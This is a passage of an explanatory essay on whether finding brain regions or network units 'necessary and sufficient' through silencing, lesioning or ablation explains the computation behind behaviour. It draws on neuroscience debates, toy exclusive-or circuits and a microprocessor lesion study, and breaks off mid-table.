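# Whether necessity shown by neural silencing explains the underlying computation

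## What a silencing experiment shows

Neuroscientists silence part of the brain to find out what it contributes to behaviour. They use light, a drug or a genetic tool to temporarily stop the activity of chosen neurons or a whole region, then compare what the animal does with and without that activity. If the behaviour fails or gets worse, they call the part necessary for it. An older method, lesioning, removes the tissue permanently. The counterpart in artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, is ablation. A researcher replaces a component's activation (the number or numbers it passes on to the rest of the network) with zero, its average, or its value on another input, and measures how the network's output changes.

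Whether a finding of necessity explains a behaviour depends on what needs explaining, though researchers often treat it as a full or nearly full explanation. A brain turns sights and sounds into actions through a sequence of operations on internal variables, called its algorithm. Researchers can know that a region is necessary for an action without knowing which of those operations it performs, or whether it performs any of them.

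### Running the experiment

Silencing methods differ mainly in how fast they act and how far their effects spread. Slonina, Poole and Bizley (2022) compared five of them in *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, a review of work on the auditory cortex, which processes sound.

| Method | How it stops activity | Timescale | A known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion | Removes the tissue | Permanent | Connected areas can degenerate |
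| Drug | Switches on inhibition in the region | Minutes to several days | The drug can spread to neighbouring tissue |
| Cooling | Lowers the temperature so that neurons fire less | Starts within minutes, wears off within an hour | Cooled blood vessels can chill other areas |
| Chemogenetics | A drug acts on receptors that researchers have added genetically to chosen neurons | Minutes to hours | Only some of the target neurons may carry the receptor |
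| Optogenetics | Light acts on light-sensitive proteins that researchers have added in the same way | Milliseconds to hours | Light may not reach deep tissue, and it produces heat |

*Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (Quintana, Bounds and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on mouse vision. The researchers trained mice to report faint visual patterns and estimated each animal's detection threshold, roughly the contrast at which it notices the pattern half the time. They then used light to silence the primary visual cortex, or V1, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex. In ten mice, the light excited inhibitory neurons, which shut down their neighbours. In thirteen others, it suppressed the excitatory neurons directly on a third of the trials, and each mouse's remaining trials served as the comparison. With both methods, the mice became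 much worse at seeing faint patterns.

The same light made no difference to four mice whose neurons lacked the light-sensitive protein, which is limited evidence that the light itself was not distracting or harming the animals. Electrode recordings in the cortex showed that the direct method cut responses to a full-contrast pattern by about 83%. The silencing was therefore incomplete, as is normal. Slonina and colleagues warn that other areas may still respond to the leftover activity as if it were a real signal, even when it no longer carries information about the stimulus.

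V1 was therefore necessary for the task in the experimenters' sense that performance dropped when they silenced it under the conditions they tested. A part of a brain counts as sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. In one experiment that Slonina and colleagues describe, electrically stimulating one patch of a monkey's auditory cortex pushed the monkey's judgements about sounds towards the category that matched the stimulated cells' preferred frequency, while stimulating another patch did not. In an artificial network, researchers can also call a part sufficient if the behaviour survives when they ablate everything else.

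Biologists don't use "necessary" and "sufficient" in their strict logical sense here, and they still argue over whether to keep the words. In *Claims of necessity and sufficiency are not well suited for the study of complex systems*, published in The Transmitter, Grace Lindsay points out that a brainstem structure called "sufficient" for a mouse's cries still needs vocal cords and lungs to produce them. A brain region can also be sufficient for a function without being necessary for it. *From Engrams to Pathologies of the Brain* gives the example of the dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus. Several studies had argued that retrieving a memory does not require it, which could easily have deterred researchers from discovering that activating it is enough to bring a memory back.

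Even a clean finding of necessity holds only for the conditions of the experiment. When Quintana and colleagues left the light on for whole sessions, the same mice's thresholds were back near normal by the first full day, even though V1 was still suppressed. The result also depends on the stimuli. Animals with auditory cortex lesions struggle to tell rising tones from falling ones when both sweep across the same frequencies, but Slonina and colleagues report only a mild deficit when the two ranges partly overlap. In that case, an animal can use the first or last frequency it hears without working out the direction of the sweep.

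Negative results need equally careful interpretation. In a cooling study from the same review, researchers shut down the primary auditory cortex and a neighbouring area called the dorsal zone, first separately and then together. Only the joint shutdown produced the large loss of sound localisation that researchers had previously attributed to the primary cortex. Someone who had silenced the areas only one at a time and found small effects could have wrongly concluded that neither mattered much.

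### From "necessary" to "how it works"

Gomez-Marin, in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*, describes how experimenters usually move from result to explanation. They call a circuit necessary if inhibiting it abolishes the behaviour, and sufficient if activating it produces the behaviour. When a circuit meets both conditions, it is called "the cause", and people regard the behaviour as more or less explained.

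The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand an information-processing system, and these levels are the standard tool for identifying what a silencing experiment leaves unexplained. The computational level covers what problem the system solves and why. The algorithmic level covers the internal representations the system uses and the operations it performs on them. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those operations.

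Marr thought that trying to understand perception by studying only neurons was like trying to understand flight by studying only feathers. In *Neuroscience Needs Behavior* (2017), Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues add that the bird's problem is to fly, flapping its wings is how it does so, and the feathers are part of the physical means. A plucked bird cannot fly, so feathers are necessary for its flight, but someone who had learned only that would not know that it flies by flapping its wings. Krakauer and colleagues complain that neuroscientists too often mistake the ability to change a behaviour for an understanding of it.

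Two animals can solve the same problem with different algorithms, as sound localisation shows. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. In 1948 Jeffress proposed how the brain could turn this delay into a location. Signals from the two ears travel along paths of different lengths to a row of neurons, each of which fires only when both signals arrive together, so which neuron fires depends on where the sound came from. Later experiments largely confirmed this scheme in barn owls, but gerbils use a different algorithm on a different circuit.

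Silencing the relevant cells would probably spoil localisation in both species, and in each case researchers would conclude that the cells are necessary for locating sounds. Researchers knew what to look for in the owl because they already had Jeffress's hypothesis. That order of events does not rule out the possibility of working from the cells upwards, though Krakauer and colleagues find it hard to imagine.

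On Van Bree's (2023) account in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, a mechanism needs both an algorithm and the physical parts that realise it. Interventions on the brain, such as silencing, only narrow down where and when a mechanism operates. Van Bree calls this stage of research "premechanism" because it leaves open how the parts interact to carry out an algorithm.

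The most important distinction for interpreting silencing results is between causal relevance and causal role. A part is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour, while its causal role is the operation it performs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* similarly distinguishes citing a cause from describing a mechanism. For example, smoking explains lung cancer in one sense, even for someone who doesn't know how smoke produces a tumour.

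Barack, Miller and colleagues give an example from fear learning in *A call for more clarity around causality in neuroscience* (2022). An animal has learned to associate a sound with something frightening, and now the sound alone sets off fear. Randomly disturbing either the ear or the amygdala, a structure central to storing fearful memories, changes the fear response, so both are causes by the test of intervention. Many neuroscientists would still say that the amygdala causes the reaction and the ear does not. The test doesn't support that distinction, but the amygdala does differ from the ear in its role, since the ear does the same job for every behaviour that depends on hearing.

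Barack and colleagues also report the opposing view, that neuroscientists should keep to the broad notion of cause. The brain is full of loops and spreads its processing over many areas, so on this view, looking for the one place that "produces" a behaviour oversimplifies the brain. That is a fair objection to looking for a single area that produces fear, but neuroscientists still need to find out what each part does. Defenders of the broad notion also want to know the specific ways in which events in the brain influence one another.

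Bassett and Bertolero (2019) argue in *On the nature of explanations offered by network science* that when neuroscientists say "causality" they often mean only necessity. In their hypothetical example, an experimenter destroys a region that is active during a cognitive task, finds that the animal can no longer do the task, and concludes that the region performs the computation. But the destroyed region may instead have supplied input to another region that performs it. Barack and colleagues list the same hazard as diaschisis, the clinical term for a change in one area's function after damage to a distant area that sends it input.

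Bassett and Bertolero use a dirt bike as an analogy. If the chain snaps and the rear wheel stops, we shouldn't infer that the chain generates the force, because it only transmits force from the engine. Their brain example is the arcuate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres linking two language areas. People who lose it can't learn new words. If that were the only evidence, they argue, we would know that word learning needs the bundle but have no mechanistic model of what the bundle does.

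Bassett and Bertolero propose adding other kinds of evidence, particularly correlations. People with more robust fibres in the arcuate fasciculus learn language better, and the pathway strengthens as language develops. Bassett and Bertolero say the combined findings are consistent with the bundle carrying information during word learning but don't prove it. Their bike analogy shows why this caution is right, since the chain's speed would rise and fall with the wheel's whether the chain generated the force or only transmitted it. We can rule out a force-generating chain because we know how the engine, sprockets and chain connect. They also ask for that kind of description, which seems to contribute more than the correlation does.

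*A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency*, an article on consciousness research, uses spatial memory in rats to illustrate how the two sorts of evidence are combined. Some researchers put rats in familiar mazes and recorded activity in the hippocampus. Others inhibited the hippocampus and observed how well the rats found their way. When the results of both kinds of experiment match, scientists usually infer that the component belongs to the mechanism. The philosopher Craver calls the principle behind this inference mutual manipulability. Belonging to the mechanism is more than just being relevant to the behavior, but it doesn't establish what the component computes. A rat's hippocampus could pass both tests by storing a map, by comparing the present view with remembered ones, or by counting turns.

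A brain part's role in a behaviour can be broadly permissive or instructive, and silencing either kind of part can abolish the behaviour. A permissive part must be present for the behaviour to occur, but its activity does not determine what the behaviour is, whereas an instructive part's activity shapes it. *Permissive and instructive causality*, a paper on mental health, compares a permissive cause to an open door, which lets people walk through but does not determine who does. Quintana and colleagues explain that a permissive brain region might supply only the steady background input that keeps another region responsive.

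### Three circuits for exclusive-or

In a small enough circuit one can write down every operation and see exactly how much a silencing result leaves open. Exclusive-or is a function of two inputs, x1 and x2, each of which is either 0 (off) or 1 (on). The output should be 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. If "01" stands for x1 = 0 and x2 = 1, the right answers on 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Here are three circuits that compute it, each with two hidden units between the inputs and the output:

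- **Circuit A** has an OR unit, which is on if at least one input is on, and an AND unit, which is on if both are. The output is on when OR is on and AND is off.
- **Circuit B** has one unit for "x1 and not x2" and one for "x2 and not x1". The output is on when either of them is.
- **Circuit C** has an OR unit and a NAND unit, which is on unless both inputs are on. The output is on when OR and NAND are both on.

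All three are always right, so nobody could tell them apart from their inputs and outputs. The next step is to set each hidden unit to zero in turn, which is the counterpart of silencing a neuron.

| Circuit | Unit set to zero | Output on 00, 01, 10, 11 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | None | 0, 1, 1, 0 | None |
| A | OR | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 01 and 10 |
| A | AND | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 11 |
| B | x1 and not x2 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 10 |
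| B | x2 and not x1 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 01 |
| C | OR | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 01 and 10 |
| C | NAND | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 01 and 10 |

In circuit A, the output cannot turn on without the OR unit, so silencing that unit makes the circuit miss both inputs where the answer is 1. Without the AND unit, the output copies OR, which is correct except on 11. In circuit B, each unit handles one of the two inputs where the answer is 1, so silencing a unit makes the circuit miss that input. In circuit C, the output needs both units, so silencing either one keeps the output off for every input.

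An experimenter who reported only whether the circuit still worked would conclude that each of the six units is necessary for exclusive-or. That would be true, but it would not show that there were three different circuits. The conclusion also depends on which inputs are tested. If the trials leave out 11, circuit A performs perfectly without its AND unit, and the experimenter would report the unit as unnecessary.

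The errors carry more information. If the experimenter has already listed A, B and C as the only candidates, the errors show which one is being tested. Only A ever fails on input 11. Whichever unit is silenced, B fails on just one input, either 10 or 01, while C fails on both.

Without that list, we can infer much less from the errors. If silencing a unit produces errors on 01 and 10, that unit could be OR in circuit A, either unit in circuit C, or a unit in a circuit that nobody has thought of. For example, a circuit D could have an OR unit and an EQUAL unit, which is on when the two inputs match. Its output is on when OR is on and EQUAL is off, so it also computes exclusive-or. Silencing OR causes errors on 01 and 10, and silencing EQUAL causes an error on 11. These are the same errors as in circuit A.

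Yet the OR unit does a different job in the two circuits. In D, the EQUAL unit already determines the answer, since exclusive-or is its opposite, and OR only supplies the drive needed to turn the output on. If OR is held permanently on, D still gets every input right, but A goes wrong on 00. OR is therefore permissive in D and instructive in A, even though the silencing results are identical. (EQUAL is harder to compute than AND and would need extra units, but that would not show up in the errors either.) Recording could distinguish the circuits, because on 00 EQUAL is on and AND is off, but an experimenter would have to think of circuit D first to know to look at 00.

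Tests of sufficiency help a little. The experimenter keeps both inputs off, switches on one hidden unit at a time, and checks whether the output comes on. Switching on OR turns on the output in circuits A and C, as does switching on either unit in circuit B. Switching on AND in A does not, and NAND in C is already on while the output is off. These results distinguish B from the other two circuits, but in both A and C, one unit is still labelled "necessary and sufficient" and the other only necessary.

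Silencing causes different errors in A and C even though both encode the same variable, whether the two inputs are on together. Their codes are reversed, since the AND unit in A turns on when both inputs are on and the NAND unit in C turns off. Setting the unit to zero therefore has opposite meanings. In A, zero means "not both", which is correct for every input except 11, so only 11 fails. In C, zero means "both", which is correct only for 11. The output is still correct on 00, where OR keeps it off anyway, but it is wrong on 01 and 10. Forcing the units to one swaps the errors, so that A fails on 01 and 10 and C fails on 11.

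Silencing a unit sets its output to zero, which the rest of the circuit processes like any other value. The size and pattern of a deficit therefore depend partly on what zero represents in that circuit's code. The same problem arises in a brain wherever neurons signal something by firing less. In an artificial network, the researcher can choose the replacement value. One option is the interchange intervention, which replaces the unit's value with the one it takes on another input. Before intervening, the researcher uses a stated algorithm to predict how the output should change.

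## The dispute over "necessary and sufficient" neurons

The OR unit passed both tests in two of the exclusive-or circuits, A and C, so an experimenter would call it "necessary and sufficient". Neuroscientists have argued for decades over what that phrase means for real neurons. Some of the argument is about wording, but the more important part is about whether such a claim, even if true, explains a behaviour.

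The phrase "necessary and sufficient" became a formal test in research on command neurons, single cells that seemed able to set off a whole behaviour. Biologists had been using the term "command neuron" loosely, for cells that might play quite different roles. *The command neuron concept* proposed reserving it for a neuron that is both necessary and sufficient to initiate a given behaviour, but warned that this labelling could hinder the discovery of behaviour's complex causes. Lindsay notes in The Transmitter that the earliest studies used simple invertebrate circuits, where the neurons were only a connection or two away from the behaviour. Researchers now apply the phrase to populations of thousands of neurons deep in a mouse's brain.

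### The argument from logic

Motojiro Yoshihara and Motoyuki Yoshihara want biologists to drop the phrase "necessary and sufficient" almost everywhere. In *"Necessary and sufficient" in biology is not necessarily necessary* (2018), they argue that the phrase has the authority of formal logic but loses its logical meaning in biology. In logic, being a rectangle is necessary for being a square, and being a square is sufficient for being a rectangle. A condition that is both necessary and sufficient for something is true in exactly the same cases as that thing. For example, a polygon is a square if and only if it has four equal sides and four equal angles.

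Suppose we read claims about neurons in the same way. If activity in certain neurons is necessary for attack, the animal never attacks unless those neurons are active. If the activity is sufficient, the animal attacks whenever they are active. If it is both, the animal attacks when these neurons are active and at no other time.

Experiments don't establish anything that strong. Researchers usually silence the neurons in a setting where the animal would otherwise attack, such as with an intruder in its cage, and find that it doesn't. They activate the neurons in a setting where the animal would otherwise stay calm, and find that it attacks. To combine the two findings into "if and only if", they would have to assume that each also holds in the other setting and in every setting they didn't test.

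The Yoshiharas object most to the word "sufficient". The Neurocritic's *An epidemic of "Necessary and Sufficient" neurons* (2018) quotes passages in which they accept that switching on one gene or neuron can be enough to trigger an effect, but deny that it is enough to produce the whole effect. For example, biologists often describe the gene *eyeless* as necessary and sufficient for retinal development, although the process needs other genes too. The Yoshiharas would replace "necessary and sufficient" with "indispensable and inducing", and would describe the results of optogenetic activation with verbs such as "triggers" or "initiates".

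They also think the strict test has led biologists to overlook real command neurons. By their count, only three neurons pass it, one each in the lobster, the sea slug *Aplysia* and the fruit fly. Nature's *The phrase 'necessary and sufficient' blamed for flawed neuroscience* (2018) gives their example of an overlooked neuron, the Mauthner cell, which is responsible for a fast escape reflex in fish and amphibians.

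David Anderson, a neuroscientist, and Paul Sternberg, a geneticist, defend the phrase. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of "necessity and sufficiency"*, reply that the Yoshiharas have mistaken a summary of experiments for a definition. A definition is where one would expect the strict sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* uses the example of Cockneys, who are traditionally all and only the people born within the sound of London's Bow Bells. Geneticists, by contrast, have spent about 70 years using the two words for the results of two kinds of experiment:

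- A gene is **necessary** for a process if a loss-of-function mutation, which disables the gene, prevents the process.
- A gene is **sufficient** for it if a gain-of-function mutation, which adds to the gene's activity, makes the process happen to excess, or at a time or place where it normally wouldn't.

The two sides draw opposite conclusions from redundant genes. Suppose either of two genes can start a process on its own. Boosting one starts the process, but disabling one changes nothing, because the other takes over. Each gene is therefore sufficient but not necessary. The Yoshiharas argue that this shows the words have lost their logical meaning, because a set of properties that describes squares and nothing else must also be necessary for being a square. Anderson and Sternberg accept the example and add the opposite case, a process that needs several genes together, where each is necessary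 but none is sufficient. In their view, "necessary and sufficient" describes the genes that give a positive result in both experiments.

Anderson and Sternberg have the stronger logical argument, because they never assert the equivalence that the Yoshiharas refute. They explicitly say that a gene labeled both necessary and sufficient may not be the only necessary one, and that the process might occur without it under other conditions. But the phrase "necessary and sufficient" then means less than it might seem to, and the Yoshiharas worry that people will read more into it.

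Anderson and Sternberg answer that outsiders either understand how biologists use "necessary and sufficient" or ask about it, and that no biologist thinks a gene could do its work in a test tube of water. This answers the objection that neurons can't be sufficient for a mouse's cries because the cries also need lungs. It is less reassuring if Gomez-Marin is right that neuroscientists themselves go on to treat a circuit that passes the tests for both necessity and sufficiency as "the cause" of a behaviour.

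The choice of words probably matters less than either side suggests. When Anderson and Sternberg state a sufficiency claim in full, they write that activating a cell type is "sufficient to trigger" a behaviour when the experimenter changes nothing else. "Trigger" is one of the verbs the Yoshiharas prefer. Nature joked in 2018 that "indispensable and inducing" had appeared in only one paper, the Yoshiharas' own. Slonina and colleagues have since used both terms alongside "necessity" and "sufficiency".

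### From one gene to thousands of neurons

Anderson and Sternberg concede that neuroscientists usually silence and activate a whole population of neurons, so the two results may come from different cells within it. A geneticist who calls a gene necessary and sufficient, by contrast, has disabled and boosted the same gene.

This can happen even with two cells. A single pair of neurons controls feeding in the fruit fly. Anderson and Sternberg point out that activating one of them might be enough to start feeding, while preventing feeding might require silencing both. Each neuron would then be sufficient, but neither would be necessary on its own, as with the redundant genes.

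The same problem arises on a much larger scale in a part of the mouse hypothalamus that controls aggression, which Dayu Lin and Anderson identified in 2011. NYU Langone Health's *The Circuitry of Sex & Aggression* describes it as a nucleus of only about 10,000 neurons that is necessary and sufficient for male aggression. In later work on a genetically defined population there, activating the neurons triggered attacks and inhibiting them stopped naturally occurring ones.

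Suppose that the population contains two groups of cells. The first can start an attack, but neurons elsewhere can also start one if this group is silenced. The second is required for any attack but can't start one. Activating the whole population produces an attack because of the first group, and silencing the whole population prevents one because of the second. The population is therefore necessary and sufficient, even though no neuron in it is both.

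That example is invented, but the real region does not seem to be uniform. Recordings in freely moving mice showed that some of its cells encode different phases of aggression, and in females it has two subdivisions involved in different social behaviours.

Anderson and Sternberg suggest describing such neurons as "necessary and also sufficient, as a population". That wording is accurate, and it does not imply that the population performs a single operation.

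Controlling neurons one at a time would remove this ambiguity, but this is possible in very few animals. It also wouldn't solve a harder problem, which is that passing both tests shows a neuron is somewhere on the path to a behavior but not what it does there. Researchers have traced the fly's feeding circuit from the taste neurons to the motor neurons that extend its proboscis, with three layers of neurons in between. Most neurons along the path were necessary and sufficient for extending the proboscis. They can't all do the same job, because taste signals enter at one end, hunger signals amplify the activity along the way, and motor commands leave at the other.

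### Fuel and accelerator

The Yoshiharas also doubt that showing neurons are necessary for a behavior is very informative. They imagine an animal that loses the neurons controlling its legs and becomes less aggressive only because it is less energetic.

Anderson and Sternberg agree that this could happen, but say it confuses necessity with the separate question of whether a part is permissive or instructive. They call a gene permissive if a process requires it but extra gene activity doesn't speed up or enhance the process. Fuel is permissive because a car needs it to move but goes no faster on a full tank than on half a tank. The accelerator is instructive because pressing it harder makes the car go faster. The transmission is also instructive because it changes the power output in steps.

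Loss-of-function experiments alone can't distinguish these parts, because the car doesn't run if any one of them is missing. The experimenter has to increase a part's activity and see whether the output changes with it, so Anderson and Sternberg say the distinction requires gain-of-function experiments.

The exclusive-or circuits partly support them. Holding the OR unit on could distinguish circuit A from circuit D when silencing it could not.

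The NAND unit in circuit C is harder to classify. It is already on when both inputs are off, so activating it then changes nothing and it looks permissive. But when both inputs are on, C gives the right output only because NAND turns off, and forcing NAND to stay on causes an error. An activation experiment can therefore miss an instructive part if it omits the conditions in which that part normally turns off.

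We learn little about a part's causal role from finding that it is instructive, even if the finding is correct. In a car, the accelerator and the transmission are both instructive, but the accelerator controls how hard the engine works, while the transmission controls how the engine's power reaches the wheels.

### Whether a correct claim explains the behaviour

Krakauer and colleagues complain that neuroscientists mistake the power to change a behaviour for an understanding of it, an objection that careful wording can't answer. In their view, someone can know the necessary and sufficient conditions for evoking a behaviour and still be far from knowing the rules a robot would need to perform it.

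Their example is slow movement in Parkinson's disease. Patients lose cells that produce the chemical messenger dopamine, and medication that raises dopamine restores some of their speed for a time. Researchers therefore have evidence from both the loss of dopamine and its replacement, but neither result explains why losing dopamine slows people down.

Behavioural experiments with patients suggested that people choose a speed by weighing effort against accuracy, and that this weighting is skewed in Parkinson's, so patients have less implicit motivation to move fast. Other researchers then designed similar experiments for mice and found cells in the dorsal striatum, a structure deep in the brain, whose activity tracked the vigour of movement. Silencing those cells reduced vigour.

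The mouse experiment is an ordinary silencing study, as Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge. It is more informative than most because the researchers already had an idea of which quantity the brain was adjusting, but it doesn't show how the neurons weigh effort against accuracy.

A second argument extends the point that owls and gerbils locate sounds with different circuits and algorithms. One circuit can also produce different behaviours, and one person can use several algorithms. When experimenters disturb people's movements, for instance by rotating what they see of their own reach, people gradually correct for it. Several algorithms contribute to this correction, including learning from reward and deliberate strategy, although it can look like a single process of learning from errors in the cerebellum. Their shares depend on the instructions and feedback that people receive. If silencing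 a region made this learning worse, the experimenter would still have to find out which algorithm was impaired.

Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the properties of one circuit show at best one particular solution, not a general design principle. That seems right, but it is a weaker objection than the first, since many neuroscientists would be happy to know how one particular animal does it.

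Krakauer and colleagues think the wording of many papers makes a causal finding sound like an explanation. Researchers write that a circuit "mediates", "underlies" or "regulates" a behaviour, which only restates the finding. Gomez-Marin jokes that gravity "mediates" a mouse's escape from a cat.

Artificial systems make the point testable, because researchers can inspect all of their parts. Krakauer and colleagues cite a study that applied neuroscience's methods to a microprocessor and failed to recover its known design. *Reducing maladaptive behavior in neuropsychiatric disorders using network modification* (2025) presents a network model of drinking that persists despite unpleasant consequences. The model had three processing nodes, and silencing one often caused minor deficits in several behaviours at once. Most nodes encoded some information about every input and output. The researchers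 could tell which nodes contributed most to certain behaviours, but not exactly what each one did.

### What experimenters do, say and mean

Gomez-Marin attributes the habit of calling such a circuit "the cause" to two leaps of interpretation. Experimenters leap from what they do to what they say, and from what they say to what they mean, namely that the circuit explains the behaviour.

Gomez-Marin thinks that claims of sufficiency leave out the experimenter's role. When researchers report that a circuit is sufficient for a cat to chase a mouse, he thinks they have shown that "it is sufficient for us to activate circuit X". He quotes the philosopher Ernest Nagel on a similar case, in which the lights go on because someone turns a switch. The person only has to turn the switch, but the light also depends on many unmentioned conditions. Gomez-Marin would therefore call the circuit only "relatively"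 sufficient and only contingently necessary, under the conditions of the experiment. He adds that most such claims hold for an average over many trials and animals, and may not be true of each individual.

Anderson and Sternberg could accept all of this, since they already treat "necessary and sufficient" as shorthand. The more serious problem is what researchers take the phrase to mean. Turning a circuit off and on mainly shows whether a behaviour occurs, and Gomez-Marin argues that we learn little from it about how the behaviour is organised.

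Gomez-Marin proposes thinking of behaviour as control. An animal acts to keep its perceptions near some goal, and it resists whatever pushes them away, including the experimenter. On this view, a causal chain from neurons to behaviour leaves out the feedback from the behaviour to the animal. He only sketches this alternative, and it doesn't follow from his criticism, which would stand without it. But it suggests another reason for caution about negative results, because an animal may reach the same goal by another route while a circuit is silenced.

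### Showing where to look

Anderson and Sternberg decline to settle what counts as understanding. They acknowledge that astronomers worked out the laws of planetary motion without adding or removing a planet. But they argue that biology is different, because so many components of a living system change together that correlations alone can't show which ones deserve study.

Anderson and Sternberg give the biological clock as one example. Researchers spent years on genes and proteins that rose and fell over the day but turned out to be only readouts of the clock. Then Konopka and Benzer discovered the *per* genes, which are central to the clock. Cancer researchers similarly spent decades on changes in cell membranes and internal scaffolding before genetic tests identified the genes that turn cells cancerous. Anderson and Sternberg call tests of necessity and sufficiency "a critical first step,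 not a solution". They borrow James Watson's remark about the experiment showing that viruses carry hereditary information in nucleic acids, that such experiments may not give the answer but "they show you where to look".

This is a good defence of doing the experiments, and critics such as Krakauer and colleagues say they fully acknowledge the value of interventions. The remaining disagreement is about the order of work. Krakauer and colleagues think detailed study of the behaviour should usually come first, because it supplies the hypotheses needed to interpret a neural result.

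The philosopher Aliya Rumana defends the opposite order in *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience*, a later exchange in The Transmitter. She describes research on how people stop an action they have already begun. Brain scans linked stopping to a region of the right frontal cortex. This link didn't explain how people stop, as she says, but it did direct attention to the region's connections. In 2004 Adam Aron and Russell Poldrack proposed that the region sends its stop signal along an unusually short pathway, so that the signal can arrive in time to cancel the action.

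Rumana's case shows that locating a function can lead to a partial explanation, though the evidence came from scans, not silencing. It also gives some support to Krakauer and colleagues, because a short pathway explains stopping only if we think of stopping as a race between two signals. That is an idea about the algorithm, and the scans alone could not have supplied it.

In the same exchange, the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell thinks the usual experiments concentrate on one kind of cause, the activity in one set of neurons that drives activity in the next. But the effect of that activity depends on how the receiving neurons are connected and what it takes to make them fire. For example, an animal may learn to approach when it hears a tone that predicts a reward, and later learn to avoid the tone if it comes to predict punishment. The auditory cortex may send the same signal both times, but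 other regions respond to it differently. An experimenter who activated the same auditory neurons before and after the change might therefore report that they were sufficient for opposite behaviours.

### Sufficient under which conditions?

Lindsay bases her case against the phrase on this kind of dependence. A complex behaviour needs a large set of circumstances that are jointly sufficient, though none is sufficient alone. Neuroscientists almost never know the full set. They rarely know the state of the circuits between the neurons they activate and the behaviour they observe, and chemicals called neuromodulators can drastically change how those circuits work.

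Slightly different experiments can therefore lead to different conclusions. Lindsay suggests that a change in how two animals meet might alter the state of one brain area, and so change what happens when researchers activate another area that sends signals to it. In real experiments, activating the aggression neurons in a male mouse placed in another male's cage can make him attack, but not if he has been living with other males. If researchers genetically disable his ability to sense pheromones, activating the neurons makes him attack even if he has been living with other males.

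Lindsay argues that sufficiency is always conditional, and that neuroscientists should spend their time understanding the conditions. In her view, looking for the neurons that are necessary and sufficient for a behaviour makes sense if we treat the behaviour as a thing, but if we treat it as a process, the aim is to build a model that reproduces how the neural system changes over time and responds to interventions. Both approaches use silencing, but the second treats the results as evidence for or against a model.

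Researchers have begun to work this way with the fruit fly, using its connectome, a map of the connections between its neurons. The map shows which neurons can affect one another but not how strongly. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (2024) proposes measuring these strengths by using light to change a chosen neuron's activity. The experimenter decides when the light comes on, so its timing is independent of what the brain was already doing. If the light acts directly only on the chosen neuron, any average change in a second neuron must come through the first. Dividing the change in the second neuron by the change in the first gives an estimate of how strongly the first influences the second.

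Other researchers have simulated the whole fly brain with simple model neurons. Each one keeps a running total of its inputs, which decays over time, and fires when the total reaches a threshold. According to *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, these researchers silence neurons in the simulation to test necessity and activate them to test sufficiency, then test the model by checking its predictions in living flies.

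A simulation can predict the effects of silencing without making the algorithm clear. Krakauer and colleagues quote Richard Dawkins's view that even a complete wiring diagram, with a record of every nerve impulse, would leave us looking for general principles. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (2026) uses a one-bit memory to illustrate the kind of description Krakauer and colleagues want. The memory's internal state has two stable resting points, and a pulse of input can push it from one to the other. This describes the algorithm without mentioning particular neurons. A modeller still has to show how the activity of real neurons carries it out.

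## Lesioning every transistor of a microprocessor

The microprocessor study that Krakauer and colleagues cite tested lesioning on a system that engineers designed and fully understand. If an experimenter breaks part of a chip and infers what that part does, anyone can look up whether the inference is right.

The idea grew out of Lazebnik's (2002) *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, which jokingly imagines biologists trying to repair a radio with the methods of their own field. They buy a large supply of identical working radios and remove components one at a time, or shoot the radios with metal particles and study the ones that stop playing. A lucky postdoc finds that the music depends on a wire connecting a long metal rod to the rest of the radio, so the biologists name the rod the Most Important Component. Then a student in another laboratory finds a graphite object that some radios need instead,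 and someone else finds a switch that determines which of the two a radio needs.

Anyone who knows radios will probably recognise two aerials for different wavebands. The biologists have correctly worked out which parts are necessary and when, but they still couldn't fix a radio whose parts are intact but badly tuned. Lazebnik thought they lacked the engineers' formal language, in which a circuit diagram gives every connection and the key quantities for each part.

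### Breaking the chip one transistor at a time

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this experiment on the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. The Visual6502 team had already photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, are connected. A simulation built from this wiring was accurate enough to run old video games, and it gave the state of every transistor at every moment.

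Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They damaged one transistor at a time, started each game and checked whether the chip drew the first frame.

| Games that failed to start | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

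By the usual standard, each of the 186 transistors in the second row is necessary for one game and not for the other two. An experimenter who knew nothing about chips might claim to have discovered Donkey Kong transistors. Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading".

Their test was also cruder than the word "lesion" suggests. They forced each transistor permanently on instead of removing it, and they checked only whether the chip drew the first frame. A chip that drew the frame and then ran the game wrongly would have counted as unharmed, so some of the 1,565 transistors that seemed to make no difference may matter later in a game.

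### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

The 6502 goes through the same cycle whichever game it is running, and no part of it is dedicated to Donkey Kong. The game is a list of instructions in memory. The chip fetches the next instruction, and a decoder turns it into electrical signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. If the instruction is to add the numbers in two registers, which are small stores that hold one byte each, the arithmetic logic unit adds them and the chip stores the result. The chip then fetches another instruction.

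The arithmetic logic unit contains an adder, which is built partly from one-bit adders. These are made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors. A basic one-bit adder takes two bits and produces a sum and a carry. The sum is the exclusive-or of the inputs, and the carry is 1 only if both inputs are 1. To add longer numbers, the chip passes the carry to the next bit, as people do when they add on paper.

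Suppose that one transistor controls the carry out of the lowest bit. When it is on, it pulls the carry down to 0, and when it is off, the carry goes to 1. Here is what happens to two simple sums if someone damages it:

| State of the transistor | 2 + 1 | 3 + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 3 | 4 |
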